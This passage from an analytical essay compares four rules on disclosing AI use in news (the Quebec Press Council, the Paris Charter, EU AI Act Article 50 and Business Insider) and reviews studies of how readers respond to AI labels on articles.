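Readers usually can't tell whether a reporter used AI, because a council report that AI drafted can look just like one that a person wrote. Daudens gave disclosure only one sentence in his Reuters Institute interview. Citing the researcher Felix Simon, he said newsrooms need to be transparent with audiences when they use AI, but that "knowing how to do this is more complicated".

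Simon studies AI and news at the same institute. Daudens didn't name the work he had in mind, but it may have been *Or they could just not use it?* by Toff and Simon. In that experiment, readers trusted articles less when a label attributed them to AI, even though they didn't rate them as less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust.

Daudens did not say in the interview how much AI use should trigger a label or what the label should include. His 2026 post on six journalists doesn't discuss telling readers about AI use. All six had explained their methods to The Wall Street Journal or WIRED, but Daudens doesn't say whether they also tell their own audiences. He also doesn't say whether Mizal's agents keep a record of what they wrote, which an editor would need for an accurate label.

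### Four rules for the same council report

The Quebec Press Council, or Conseil de presse du Québec (2024), adopted a rule on AI in April 2024, the month Daudens joined Hugging Face. The rule covers all news media in the province, including his former employers. A person must exercise editorial control over AI-generated content before publication. Text, images and sound that AI has "substantially" generated need a clear label, built into the content so that it stays attached, where possible, when people share it. The council, which can impose only moral sanctions, also holds outlets responsible for inaccurate information even if the error came from an AI model.

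The rule does not define "substantially". Nick Lichtenberg, the Fortune journalist, rewrites AI drafts, and Daudens quotes his editor as saying that "more than 50% is Nick". The AI could still have written almost half of such a story, and a Quebec editor could reasonably argue for or against labelling it.

The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which RSF and 16 partner organisations published in November 2023, uses a different test. Outlets that follow it disclose, alongside each story, any use of AI that had a significant impact on the story's production or distribution. They also keep a public record of the AI systems they use. This test can cover stories in which AI wrote none of the text. For example, the Toronto Star's tool for sorting thousands of documents probably had a significant impact on its investigation.

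Unlike the charter, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is law. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI generated it. But Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transparency is More Than a Label* that the Act exempts text under human editorial control, which in effect leaves the decision to disclose to news organisations. The exemption also requires a person or company to hold editorial responsibility for the text.

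The exception does not cover deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or altered images, audio and video that could pass for authentic. A realistic AI picture of the council chamber would therefore need a label even if an editor had approved it. *AI-generated journalism*, an Internet Policy Review article that includes a survey of readers' expectations, calls for more specific transparency requirements in the Act.

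Business Insider is the most permissive of the four. Its editor-in-chief told staff in a memo that they could draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, which draws on reporting by the media newsletter Status.

The table applies the four to the council-meeting report, assuming in each case that the rule covers the newsroom.

| Rule | AI transcribes; the reporter writes | AI drafts; an editor reviews | AI drafts; nobody reviews |
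|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Press Council | No label | Label if much of the AI's text remains | Not allowed, even with a label |
| Paris Charter | Probably no label; list the tool in the public record | Label | Label, though the charter also keeps daily editorial choices with people |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No label | No label if someone holds editorial responsibility | Label |
| Business Insider | No label reported | Possibly no label | No rule reported |

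The middle column matters most because many newsrooms would produce the report this way. A reader in Montréal would probably see a label on a text that might carry none in Brussels. The European rule is more permissive about the unreviewed version, which a newsroom may publish if it discloses the AI's role. Redazione Zero's unreviewed articles could be lawful in Italy but would break the Quebec rule.

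The European exception also depends on review catching errors. A newsroom whose editor missed the $50,000 transcription error could probably still claim that it had reviewed the text. Its readers would then see a wrong figure without being told that software had supplied it.

### What readers say about labels

Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* cites an earlier survey in which 93.8% of news consumers said they wanted newsrooms to disclose AI use. The organisation, which advises newsrooms on earning trust, does not give the survey's sample or design there, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

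Their reactions to actual labels are less favourable. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a project in which ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put labels on real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to. Trusting News calls the 42% a majority, though it is less than half.

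These respondents chose to take part, and 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. Thirty per cent thought news organisations should never use AI, so people with strong objections were probably overrepresented. The labels and the uses of AI also differed between newsrooms.

Trusting News and Benjamin Toff, Simon's co-author, also ran two experiments that avoid some of these problems. In one, 3,995 Americans read a story from an invented news outlet, with either no label or one of several labels. Labels disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered trust in the outlet by a small but statistically significant amount. Trust also fell when the label disclosed that AI had written a first draft that a person then revised, but that difference was not statistically significant.

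The experiment does not establish that readers mind transcription more than drafting. But given its result for transcription, a newsroom covering the council may lose some trust if it discloses that it used AI only to transcribe. None of the four rules clearly requires a label in that case.

The other experiment had 2,008 participants and used real stories from Swiss Info and USA Today. Disclosing AI translation made almost no difference to trust, and the small drop for AI summaries could have been chance. Readers may have been more relaxed because they knew the outlets, because the labels linked to an AI policy, or because these uses seemed harmless. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

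### Short labels and long ones

*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) describes two current approaches: one-line labels and detailed disclosures. The evidence on which works better is mixed.

In the larger Trusting News experiment, the shortest label stated only that AI was used. Longer versions added how and why the newsroom used it and that a person had reviewed the result. Confidence in the outlet rose as the label gave more information, though it remained highest among people who saw no label or one stating that no AI was used. People who knew the most about how journalism works lost the most confidence when they saw an AI label, but more detail restored some of it.

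In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found signs of the opposite. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the results for 34. Everyone first read four short articles without a label, then eight more, either all with one-line labels or all with detailed ones. ChatGPT had produced every article from real news stories, sometimes making small edits and sometimes writing much of the text.

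Average trust scores, out of 15, were 10.3 without a label, 10.4 with a one-line label and 9.9 with a detailed label. The drop with a detailed label was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, where the score fell from 9.9 to 9.2. The score for political articles barely changed.

The design makes this hard to interpret. The articles without labels always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have affected the later scores. The detailed labels also disclosed more AI use. For a lightly edited article, the short label mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing, while the long one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, so readers may have been reacting to the additional tasks rather than the length. The Trusting News experiment is better evidence on this point because it was much larger and compared randomly assigned labels.

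Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed label. They liked its account of what the AI did and its contact address for reporting errors. Many of those who preferred the one-line label wanted the option to open a fuller explanation, which seems a sensible compromise. The one-line label has to be visible, though. In the second Trusting News experiment, only 44% of people noticed labels that appeared when they hovered over an icon, compared with more than 80% for labels in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article.

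### What readers do

Readers who report less trust may still keep reading, so their choices matter as well as their questionnaire answers. Prajod and colleagues asked participants after each session whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. They said yes in 50% of sessions without labels, 44% with one-line labels and 28% with detailed labels. The difference between no label and a detailed one narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant when the detailed label disclosed that AI had written much of the text. In those sessions, the share saying yes fell to 22%. Nobody paid anything, so these answers are closer to intentions than purchases.

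Participants could also spend a token to see an article's source. They did so about 31 times per 100 articles without a label, 42 with a short label and 46 with a detailed one. The researchers had treated checking as a sign of lower trust, but in interviews more people mentioned interest in the topic than trust. A label that leads people to check a source arguably helps them.

Another six participants failed to notice or read a label in at least one session, despite instructions to read it, and the researchers excluded them. The results therefore apply to people who noticed the labels, whereas many people reading on a phone would scroll past them.

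In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article from The Conversation about protests in California. They randomly assigned each participant to see it with either a news agency photograph, with or without a credit, or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label. Participants could then sign up for the outlet's weekly newsletter.

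The share of participants who signed up hardly changed. It was 36.5% with the uncredited photograph, 39.3% with the credited one, 37.0% with the unlabelled AI image and 37.2% with the labelled one. The study was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about eight percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. Participants did rate the outlet's quality lower with the labelled AI image than with the credited photograph, so the label seems to have affected opinions without measurably affecting sign-ups.

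One reason may be that the labels informed so few people. When asked afterwards, only 51.6% of those who saw the labelled AI image thought it was AI-generated, compared with 47.2% of those who saw the uncredited photograph. People who thought they had seen an AI image were about ten points less likely to sign up, whether or not they were right.

Adena and colleagues may be right to conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they did not assign those beliefs at random. Someone who already disliked the outlet might have been quicker to suspect a fake picture and less interested in its newsletter. The experiment also used one article and one free newsletter, which the researchers never sent, so it can't show what happens to a newspaper that labels dozens of stories a week for a year.

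### How much to tell

Trusting News recommends disclosure even if it reduces trust. It argues that audiences ask for disclosure, that journalism's ethics codes support it, and that hiding AI use could do more damage. The last argument is plausible, but none of these experiments measured how people react when they learn later that AI was used. The Vandermeersch scandal doesn't settle the question either, because his readers learned about invented quotations as well as AI use.

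CNTI's *If, When and How to Communicate Journalistic Uses of AI* reports on a discussion in which experts were more sceptical of labelling everything. Some thought that labels without a clear purpose could lead people to ignore the ones that matter, and that generic labels could mislead. A generic label would not, for example, distinguish a story in which AI corrected a comma from a court report that AI wrote and nobody reviewed.

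The Financial Times instead adjusts its disclosure to the degree of AI use. Lohn and Simon (2025), in *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum*, interviewed 12 of its senior managers and studied internal documents. The newspaper's guidelines call for more prominent disclosure when a process is more automated or has more impact, and when AI generates more of the output. Staff who are in doubt are supposed to disclose. AskFT, a chatbot that answers from the newspaper's archive without human review, carries a notice that readers are interacting with an AI system. AI help with search optimisation gets no label because readers don't see the output directly.

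The label also depends on suppliers' contracts, the risk of error, what other publishers do and the space on a phone screen. As the newspaper's product director for AI, Lohn had unusual access but also a stake in the subject. The study is informative about how the newspaper decides, but it doesn't test whether the labels work.

Even there, the principle is hard to apply. The newspaper gives its AI-generated bullet-point summaries a lighter label than it gives AskFT. Lohn and Simon say in one place that people review these summaries, and in another that the summaries are published without a journalist's review. If nobody reviews them, they arguably need a stronger label. Some readers also saw AI tools on a page and assumed that AI had written the article.

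In the summer of 2024, Cools and colleagues held three focus groups with a total of 21 Dutch participants, who wanted similar gradations in disclosure. They asked for visible labels, preferably near the author and date at the top of an article. One suggested separate labels for full, partial and minor AI use. Participants expected more explanation for political news than for sport, and more for generated text and images than for proofreading.

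Participants also said they can't tell from a label whether a story is accurate, and some said a label might put them off reading. The examples they saw may have made them more suspicious, since these came from websites flagged for AI-generated news and included a story about Volodymyr Zelensky buying a yacht with American aid. People shown carefully edited council reports might have been more forgiving. The study had only 21 participants, so it can show a range of concerns but not how common they are.

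The remaining option is to rely on editorial responsibility, as the AI Act does for reviewed text and as Business Insider's policy may do in practice. The argument for this is that readers depend on the publisher to get the story right, whatever software the reporter used. One Financial Times editor asked when AI would become "just another editorial tool" that needs no label. Two participants in the study by Prajod and colleagues cared less about the disclosure than about who was making it. But readers can't see how carefully an editor reviewed a story. A label can also prompt them to check the story before relying on it, whereas editorial responsibility tends to matter after a mistake.

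This last option satisfies accountability but not openness or transparency, the other two values Daudens named. A policy of drafting stories with AI and telling nobody is therefore hard to reconcile with his position, even if a responsible editor reads every draft.

Disclosure by degree fits Daudens's views best, although he hasn't endorsed it. His "automate" and "co-pilot" categories separate tasks by how much the machine does, and a newsroom could label each differently. His emphasis on knowing how a model was built also suggests naming the model, which a few of Prajod's participants wanted. A link to its model card would let curious readers see what its developers disclose. The Trusting News position is also compatible with his values, but he would have to accept the loss of trust, and he hasn't said whether he would.

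For the council report, a label could read: "AI transcribed this meeting and drafted the report. Our reporter checked every figure and quotation against the recording." The newsroom could put it under the headline, with links to the recording and a fuller explanation, and an address for corrections. A reader who doubted the repair bill could then hear the official say $15,000. The label's second sentence would be false if the newsroom had checked the draft only against the transcript.
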